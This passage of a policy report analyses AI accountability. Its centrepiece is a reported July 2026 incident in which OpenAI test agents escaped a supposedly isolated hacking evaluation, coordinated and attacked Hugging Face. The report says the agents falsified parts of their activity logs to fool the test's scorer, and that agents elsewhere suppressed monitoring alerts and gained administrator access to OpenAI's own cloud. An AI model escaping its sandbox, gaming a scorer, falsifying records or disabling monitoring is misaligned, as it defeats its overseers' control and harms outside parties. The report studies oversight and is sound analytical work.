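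OpenAI's later arrangements set clearer but quite restrictive rules. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Requiring confirmation could prevent one person's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding. The rule about first contact is more worrying, because an employee with bad news might want to know what the evaluator thinks before management learns that they have spoken.

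Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

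### What if the company withdraws its consent?

The case for relying on access and publication is stronger than it looked a few years ago. Anthropic changed its reports, and apparently some of its training, after people without formal power over it asked good questions. It found its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR. Publication can also reach forums that do have power. NPR reports that METR's November findings about the speed of Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation. Judging by Mansbridge's candidates and the players in Ylisalo and colleagues' game, a company's engineers may also speak more openly to METR than to a prosecutor.

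METR's agreement with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews is weaker evidence for or against METR's independence than it might seem. Suppose the risk was low each time, an independent reviewer would agree 90% of the time, and a reviewer under the company's influence would always agree. Someone who began with even odds between the two would be only 63% confident after five agreements that the reviewer was under the company's influence. METR's criticisms in those reviews are better evidence, and they suggest that it is independent. No case has yet tested how a company would treat an evaluator that called its most valuable model too dangerous to release.

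A simple calculation shows why that case is different. Suppose ending an evaluator's access would cost a company $50 million in lost trust. If the company expected the evaluator's next report to cost it $10 million, it would let the work continue. If it expected a cost of $200 million and cared only about money, it would end access. Voluntary review would then work well for moderate problems and fail for the worst ones. A public promise raises the cost of withdrawing, while a right to leave silently cuts it to almost nothing. A company also has cheaper options than ending access, such as approving fewer interviews or answering more slowly, which the public may find hard to recognise.

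Companies care about more than money, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish findings that Anthropic could have vetoed. But a developer can stop answering whenever it likes, unless it faces something like Lindberg's penalty for refusing to explain. A law could require a large developer to keep a qualified evaluator, give it access to records and staff, and publish the reasons within days if the developer ended the arrangement. METR would still have no power over releases and could not punish anyone for skipping the biological weapons test, but the company could no longer avoid METR's questions by dismissing it.

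## Who held OpenAI to account after its agents attacked Hugging Face?

METR was one of many organisations that wanted answers from OpenAI after agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is the fullest test so far of how accountability works for a frontier developer. OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, but it was still unclear what the company had known, what it had done about it, and who could make it explain.

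### What happened, and who noticed

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Testing continued after an alert in June.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and around 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 July to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

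Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming an attacker. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned it was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and staff found evidence against the company's own agents the next day. OpenAI publicly disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

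### The victim and the press

The attack had left traces on Hugging Face's own servers, so the company did not have to rely on OpenAI for the basic facts. It had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its staff then had trouble analysing the attack because safety filters on AI models blocked their work. The Record reports that they switched to a model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those filters, and the two companies investigated together.

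Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini found it more specific than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. The account was not especially hostile. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But Hugging Face could not learn from its own servers why OpenAI had continued testing after the warnings in May and June, so it depended on what OpenAI chose to share.

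Journalists had no right to answers from OpenAI, although they got some. The company's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and when Forlini asked about them, OpenAI did not reply. Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. The press could therefore embarrass OpenAI and add to the public account, but it could not require the company to complete that account.

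### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. On 10 August the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies.

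Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, so only the item on deception could apply. That item requires models to have used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring, which they thought was arguable. They also thought the evaluation probably did not excuse OpenAI from reporting, because it tested hacking in a closed environment and was not designed to produce deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The hardest part of the definition to satisfy was a material increase in catastrophic risk, since the attack did limited financial harm.

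The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. METR reported on 26 August that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But the falsifications it found were small experiments, and the agents that explained themselves were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

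Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but he gave it 16 days before METR published its findings. As quoted by Mission Local, the office's two statements don't explain which part of the definition was missing or mention any questions to OpenAI. The office could have asked questions even without the power to demand answers. Its response looks like a mild case of forum drift, made easier by a law that gave the office little to do.

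A formal report might not have helped much. If the 15-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send a short statement, and it published one on 21 July.

The hearing put more pressure on the regulator than on OpenAI. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This was useful for legislators to learn, because they can lower the threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress as an advocate of AI safety, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required annual outside audits, and an auditor might have discovered the warnings in May, but nobody can know.

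Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail" in Mission Local's words. Like the members who questioned Anthropic about its break-ins, they had no committee subpoena, so the company could refuse.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but gave it free model use that METR valued at about $400,000.

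OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Press accounts differ on the dates, with Forlini giving 7 to 13 July, the period from which nearly all the transcripts date. The warnings in late May came before both periods.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing;
- what instructions the agents received;
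- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they took steps to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated, and how;
- whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The others resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

METR's assessment excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well the company had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. An OpenAI manager who had known about the warnings in May and let testing continue would not have had to explain that decision to METR. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thought the researchers had done a good job but told Mission Local that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational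 failures".

Within these limits, METR's questions improved the account considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also spoke in detail with nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the answers. Bovens's discussion stage is meant to produce this sort of correction, and here it did so without any threat of a penalty.

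The researchers also had more evidence than they could read themselves. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and a single transcript was often longer than several novels. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. The researchers could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

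OpenAI agreed that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

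METR admitted, as it had in its report on four companies, that concern about future access influenced it. It knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after later incidents, and it says this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators would reduce this pressure.

### OpenAI's own account and its request for a stronger law

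OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* appeared on the same day as METR's findings. The company had hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. According to Forlini, OpenAI admits in the 37-page report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A company trying only to protect itself would probably not have made such significant admissions.

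The account of what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack comes mainly from OpenAI. METR did not see the company's report in advance and had agreed not to confirm its claims. CrowdStrike may have checked some of them, but it was working for OpenAI. The report also leaves out the example agent messages that OpenAI staff had presented at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

Five days before publishing its report, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

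A rule like this would address what went wrong. If it had been in force in June, OpenAI could have violated it by failing to monitor its tests properly, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. OpenAI risked little by asking for the rule in August, because a new duty would not normally apply to conduct in July. The requests that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes also don't include heavier fines or a state power to ask follow-up questions, so they would add more to what developers must do than to what they must explain.

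Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might be necessary anyway. The amount of protection would depend on whom the rules cover. If they applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's heavier duties do, a small start-up would not have to pay to comply.

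### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

State attorneys general could demand documents that METR and the press could only request. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, presents the attack as evidence that the company had failed to test its technology responsibly. The letter told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to a CNN story carried by KQ2. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). It called for OpenAI's safety protocols, records of its models' behaviour and an account of the damage.

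Before the attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had negotiated concessions during OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that he said would ensure the company prioritised safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, describes a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

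Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced it the next day. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, 118 days after it admitted responsibility. Whatever the merits of the suit, Bonta used his powers to pursue OpenAI, so this was not a case of forum drift.

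The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta also wants civil penalties.

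OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour since the attack, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. That could be a reason to investigate them too, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

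### What the state still has to prove

California makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. Some overlap with facts OpenAI has acknowledged, while others depend on exchanges outsiders have not seen.

| What the state alleges | What is already known | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs | OpenAI admits that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response | Whether staff with the authority to stop the test understood the signals |
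| OpenAI misled people about its safeguards | Its monitoring failed to stop the attack | Whether its promises were misleading when it made them |
| OpenAI's agents also broke into its own systems | OpenAI has described this in its report | Whether it made the public less safe |
| OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety | It continued testing after the early warnings | Why it continued |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | The state says OpenAI told it so | What the incidents were and how serious they were |
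| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | OpenAI says it engaged constructively | What the subpoenas required and what OpenAI provided |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

The complaint says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that its tests had involved more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI's public reply, as Boone quotes it, neither confirms nor denies the number. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the Guardian, which reported Bonta's figure, did not explain what the incidents were. An agent fetching a forbidden web page might count as one, and so might the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had to report an incident to Cal OES as a loss of control only if someone died or was hurt.

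California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is compatible with the claim about the 80 incidents, because a company can give a total without describing what it counted. A thin first response may not be obstruction, since only 47 days passed between the subpoena Bonta announced and the lawsuit, and large companies often hand over documents in stages while their lawyers negotiate what the state may see. The accusation will be much stronger if OpenAI still withholds the records after a court orders it to produce them.

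As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on anything in the case, and OpenAI does not appear to have formally responded. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November.

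### Why did California use older laws?

Bot Mutiny reports that the BBC described California's case as apparently the first by a US state over the attack. The first page of the filing cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, neither of which legislators wrote with AI in mind. That page does not cite SB 53, but breaches of SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that another law forbids.

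The older laws have clear advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which depend on what the company promised, reported or disclosed. A nuisance claim can address the danger OpenAI's testing created, and a judge who accepts it can order the company to test more safely. The claim also doesn't depend on whether OpenAI released the model. European law may be weaker here, since The Next Web reports that European reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack.

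The penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californian users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI's lawyers can therefore dispute the counting method as well as the accusations.

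The greater disadvantage of older laws is that they give developers little guidance beforehand. Nobody had told OpenAI how secure a test environment had to be, and a judge would decide only after the attack whether its precautions had been good enough. Such cases can also last long enough for a developer to train many generations of models. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000 in what became a public nuisance case, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

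A lawsuit also cannot replace reporting. Attorney General Bonta could investigate this attack because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the agents had broken into a company that never noticed, and OpenAI had kept quiet, Bonta would have had no reason to use the Unfair Competition Law, however broad it is.

### Did the threat of punishment make OpenAI disclose more?

OpenAI made its most striking early disclosures before any state had subpoenaed it. It admitted responsibility on 21 July, gave METR access eight days later, and let its staff present the attack at a conference in early August. But it had reasons to fear staying silent. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. Computer hacking can also be a crime, and KQED reports that the company said it had communicated with law enforcement. The risk that someone else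 would reveal the truth may have mattered more to OpenAI than any particular penalty.

OpenAI's public account became more guarded in some respects as legal pressure increased. By the time it published its report on 26 August, it had received the letter from 15 attorneys general and Alabama's subpoena. The report left out messages that staff had shown to a conference audience three weeks earlier. Caution about lawsuits would explain the omission, but so would concerns about security or trade secrets. OpenAI also became more open with METR that month, giving it more than four times as many transcripts as it had at first.

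If the complaint is accurate, California's investigation got OpenAI to tell the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control, a total that the company does not seem to have published itself. OpenAI allegedly refused to provide the details, and those details could expose it to further claims. Its refusal is consistent with fearing punishment for its conduct more than punishment for an incomplete answer.

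The state has also used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone reports that Bonta cites both in the complaint. The text of Alabama's subpoena, from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, also defines the intrusion partly by reference to an OpenAI blog post.

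Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI kept publishing while California was investigating it, but a competitor's lawyers might still read the complaint and advise their client to publish less. Ignoring a company's admissions would be a poor solution, because a regulator needs them to prevent the next attack. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would at least stop the candid ones from attracting all the attention.

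The overall effect of the threat is uncertain because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without it. Most likely, the threat led OpenAI to give the state some information in confidence and to be more careful about what it told the public.

### How far did each forum get?

The scores below reflect what each forum is known to have obtained by early December 2026, which may be much less than its powers allow. METR obtained detailed evidence about the agents but had agreed not to ask about the company's decisions. California's attorney general can ask about those decisions and seek a penalty, but he says he has not received proper answers.

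| Forum | Information | Discussion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Weak: no incident report required | None known | None |
| State Assembly committee | Some, from state officials | Good with officials; none known with OpenAI | None for OpenAI so far |
| Members of Congress | Weak: OpenAI withheld most of what they requested | Weak | None |
| Hugging Face | Good on the attack, from its own systems | Good: a joint investigation | Access to less restricted models; no known penalty |
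| METR and Redwood | Very good on the agents, poor on the company | Good, within seven agreed questions | Publication, but no sanction |
| The press | Some, including a few new facts | Weak: OpenAI could ignore questions | Bad publicity, with an unknown cost |
| Alabama's attorney general | Not public | A subpoena, with no public response | None so far |
| California's attorney general | Some, but disputed | Weak so far, according to the state | A pending lawsuit; no penalty yet |

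## When does answering to many forums do harm?

Attorneys general, members of Congress, journalists and outside researchers were questioning OpenAI within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. They learned less than they wanted to, but the company could fairly have complained about answering so many of them at once. Public managers often make this complaint. Bovens and colleagues repeat a joke that officials spend half their time telling forums what they plan to do and the other half explaining why they never got round to it.

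The complaint alone proves little, since a manager who dislikes a forum's questions may have good reason to fear them. Bovens and colleagues give four signs of genuine *accountability overload*:

- the demands take up an extraordinary amount of an organisation's time and energy;
- many of the standards contradict each other;
- the standards go far beyond the good practice of the organisation and others like it;
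- the standards encourage people to pursue the wrong goals or to subvert the system.

An arrangement that shows more of these signs is more likely to defeat its own purpose.

Answering to many forums can cause three problems, which need different remedies. Reporting can be too much work, as when a safety team spends the month it needed for a biological weapons test writing up the previous test for five regulators. Forums can also set contradictory standards. One might insist that the company publish its full results while another forbids it because they could help a terrorist. Finally, people can learn to look good to the forum instead of doing the job well, for example by choosing a test they know the model will pass. Scholars call this last problem the "accountability trap". Standards that nobody can meet make it worse, because pretending to comply is then the only way to satisfy the forum.

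### NASA before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in unusually cold weather. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the disagreement.

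A presidential commission investigated the technical fault and the management failures behind the Challenger disaster. In *Accountability in the Public Sector*, Romzek and Dubnick (1987) found this too narrow and looked at the people and institutions NASA was trying to satisfy. They distinguish four kinds of accountability. *Legal* accountability means obeying rules that outsiders impose, and *political* accountability means responding to constituents such as Congress and the White House. Under *bureaucratic* accountability, staff follow their superiors and internal procedures. Under *professional* accountability, managers defer to the people with the relevant expertise.

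In the 1960s NASA relied heavily on professional accountability. By the 1980s it also had to convince politicians that the shuttle could fly often enough to justify its cost, and managers had more control over technical decisions. These demands were legitimate, but the flight schedule gave managers a reason to want Challenger launched, and the hierarchy let them settle the engineers' objection without reporting it to their superiors. Romzek and Dubnick concluded that political and bureaucratic accountability distracted NASA from the professional standards that were its strength, and that this contributed to the accident. They thought the reforms that followed were as likely to make the problem worse as to improve NASA's performance.

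A single accident can't show that NASA would have cancelled the launch if it had listened more to its experts. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had not stopped the programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a similar history behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam struck its wing. Foam had come off the same part of the shuttle on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, yet NASA had not recognised the trend. The report partly supports Romzek and Dubnick, because the board found that NASA had not created all of its own constraints, and it told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for their part. But the report also shows that specialists can get used to a warning sign, so deferring to them is not always safe.

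The people who approved the Challenger launch received too little information, so the disaster is a poor example of too much reporting. The people who approve a model's release at an AI company could also be left uninformed if a researcher's doubts had to pass through several managers accountable for meeting the release date. Sending more reports to regulators would help only if those reports had to include the doubts.

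### ICANN and the five meanings of accountability

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a private non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) blames part of its early trouble on people who all wanted it to be "accountable" but meant different things by the word. He distinguishes five meanings, and people using different ones would also ask different questions about the skipped biological weapons test.

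| Meaning | What a forum would ask about the skipped test |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the company reveal that it had skipped the test? |
| Liability | Did it suffer any consequences? |
| Controllability | Did it do what the government wanted? |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the law and its own safety framework? |
| Responsiveness | Did it meet the needs of its users, who may have wanted the model sooner? |

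An organisation that tries to satisfy all five kinds of accountability may follow its overseers' orders one month and its customers' wishes the next, and end up disappointing both. Koppell calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder".

A dispute that began a few months after Koppell's article appeared shows how two of his meanings of accountability can conflict. In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with a company that wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. The US Department of Commerce, which supervised ICANN under an agreement, then received almost 6,000 letters and emails from worried members of the public and asked ICANN to delay. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007. Three years later an independent review panel found that the board had accepted in 2005 that the application met its criteria, and that going back on this was inconsistent with applying its policies neutrally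 and fairly. ICANN approved .xxx in 2011. In Koppell's terms, ICANN had been controllable at the expense of responsibility. The panel's ruling was only advisory, so the case also shows an organisation correcting itself after a forum that could not punish it had examined its reasons.

ICANN's main problem, though, may have been weak enforcement rather than contradictory expectations. According to Mueller's *ICANN Inc* (2009), private corporations normally answer to their members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, and to courts or regulators. Mueller argues that none of these checks worked for ICANN, which responded to criticism by creating more opportunities for public comment, review and participation. ICANN therefore heard from a great many people, hardly any of whom could insist on an answer.

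### Auditing as ritual

*The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power, explains how people can learn to satisfy a forum without doing better work. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. Managers respond by producing the records that auditors look for. The audit reassures everybody, but it has become what Power calls a ritual of verification. An auditor at an AI company could easily confirm that its risk committee had met four times and signed the minutes, but would find it much harder to establish whether the committee had understood the risks.

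Checking paperwork can be useful, as Olken's audits in Indonesia showed. But those auditors could also inspect the road itself, which could expose an official who had stolen gravel even if the receipts looked correct. An audit is more likely to become a ritual if the auditor sees only documents that the organisation wrote for auditors.

OpenAI may already be an example. If the company never assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project found missing, the framework it published for California described a process it mostly did not follow. OpenAI says it complied with the law.

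### What overlapping forums can catch

Several forums that examine the same conduct can compensate for each other's mistakes, though the overlap may look wasteful. Scott's *Accountability in the Regulatory State* compares this to wearing both a belt and braces, and gives the example of privately run British prisons. Their directors answered to the courts, the National Audit Office, a prisons inspectorate, an ombudsman and prison visitors. A government controller also worked inside each prison and could penalise breaches of the contract. If the controller grew too close to the director, one of the other forums would probably notice.

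Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*. They think no single mechanism is enough, and that companies, markets, civil society and governments all have a role.

Overlap works only if the forums can fail separately. Suppose three forums each have a 30% chance of noticing a skipped test. If they look independently, the chance that at least one notices is 66%. But if all three rely on the company's own report, and the company fails to disclose the skipped test half the time, that chance falls to 33%. Adding ten more forums that read the same report would raise it only to just under 50%. Adding one inspector instead, with a 40% chance of finding the gap in the company's internal records, would raise it to about 60%.

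Scott recognises that several forums can all fail together if an organisation hides the same information from them. It is also hard to know how much overlap is enough, or when another layer is just a burden. Forums may also rely on each other too much, as the villagers in Olken's study perhaps did when they stayed away from meetings because they expected an audit.

Schillemans and Bovens (2011), in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, looked for harm from overlap at five Dutch agencies that answered to both a ministry and an oversight board. Board fees were around €100,000 a year, less than a sixth of what the executives earned, and the boards mostly used documents that the agencies had already written. Senior managers' time was scarcer than money, because only they could deal with the board. One board secretary complained that staff saw some documents come round three times. The researchers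 also found blame-shifting. After one scandal, a ministry told parliament that the board should have done better, a claim that a ministry official later admitted was untrue.

But the agencies did not have Koppell's disorder. When a board and a ministry disagreed, the ministry won every time, so the managers knew whose demands came first. Different forums also raised different concerns about the same problem. Parliament ordered the State Forest Authority to run a nature reserve without human intervention, then criticised the agency when cattle and wild horses died there in cold winters. The minister wanted an explanation for the deaths, whereas the board accepted the policy and urged the agency to explain it better to the public.

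Five agencies with fairly friendly boards are a mild test, but a larger survey also suggests that the number of forums is not the main problem. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 496 heads of agencies in seven countries. Nearly all of them felt accountable to many forums, but only about half thought that these forums wanted conflicting things. Conflict was more common for regulators and large agencies. Where heads reported conflict, ministers and senior officials were more likely to attend meetings with the agency, and the heads said they collected more information before important decisions. The survey can't show that conflict caused these differences. If it did, some conflict may improve decisions, though it would also mean more meetings.

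An experiment with 270 Dutch regulators comes closer to establishing the cause. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) gave them realistic scenarios that varied the number of forums and the conflict between demands. Both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflict had the stronger effect. A developer facing contradictory demands about a dangerous model might likewise put off a decision, which would be safe only if the developer had not yet released it.

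Another forum is most likely to help if it has its own source of information or asks a different question, and if everyone knows whose decision prevails when forums disagree. Otherwise, the organisation may only end up sending the same report to one more forum.

### One incident under several laws

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model. It learns the same day that the model broke into a hospital's network and shut down its systems, and that a patient died as a result. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice. If all the rules apply and every deadline runs from that day, it will face these deadlines.

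| Rule | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, if people are still in imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 2 March |
| EU code, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 3 March |
| New York | The state's DIGIT office | 4 March |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 6 March |
| EU code, for a death | AI Office | 11 March |
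| California, for a critical safety incident | Cal OES | 16 March |

Illinois will also require a report. This is a nuisance for a company in the middle of an emergency, but the deadlines don't conflict. The developer could warn the police on Tuesday, send the same basic facts to everyone else on Wednesday, and send corrections later.

Deciding which events to report may take more work than reporting them, because forums define reportable events differently. The developer's lawyers would have to check every serious event against each definition, including the many events that turned out not to be reportable anywhere.

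Nobody can measure the combined cost of these laws yet, because two of the three state laws are not in force. But even a generous estimate is small relative to the revenue of the largest companies. If a developer employed 30 people for this work at $400,000 each, it would spend $12 million a year. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 2.4% for one just reaching the states' $500 million threshold. As at the Dutch agencies, the time of a few people may be a bigger problem than money. If 50 researchers understand a company's most dangerous tests, and each spends a fifth of the week explaining them to regulators, the company loses the equivalent of ten full-time researchers.

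So far, contradictory demands on frontier developers have come more clearly from a customer than from these laws. In early 2026, critics attacked Anthropic for weakening its safety commitments, while the Department of Defense penalised it for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Percy and d'Avila Garcez report that the dispute put a $200 million contract at risk. Simpler paperwork would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what a responsible company should do.

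### Would one federal standard be better?

AI companies have long warned that they might have to follow different rules in every state. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The companies' case is reasonable, because a developer trains a model once for the whole country and a federal agency could hire specialists whom three or more states would otherwise compete for. But the differences between California's law and New York's are currently modest. The case will become stronger if other states require incompatible tests.

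In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal law that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill, the Great American AI Act, that would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of them had helped write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

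Senate negotiators were working on a tougher proposal by September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. These two proposals are among many. Bullis (2026) reports dozens of AI bills before Congress in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Neither of the two proposals appears to have become law by early December.

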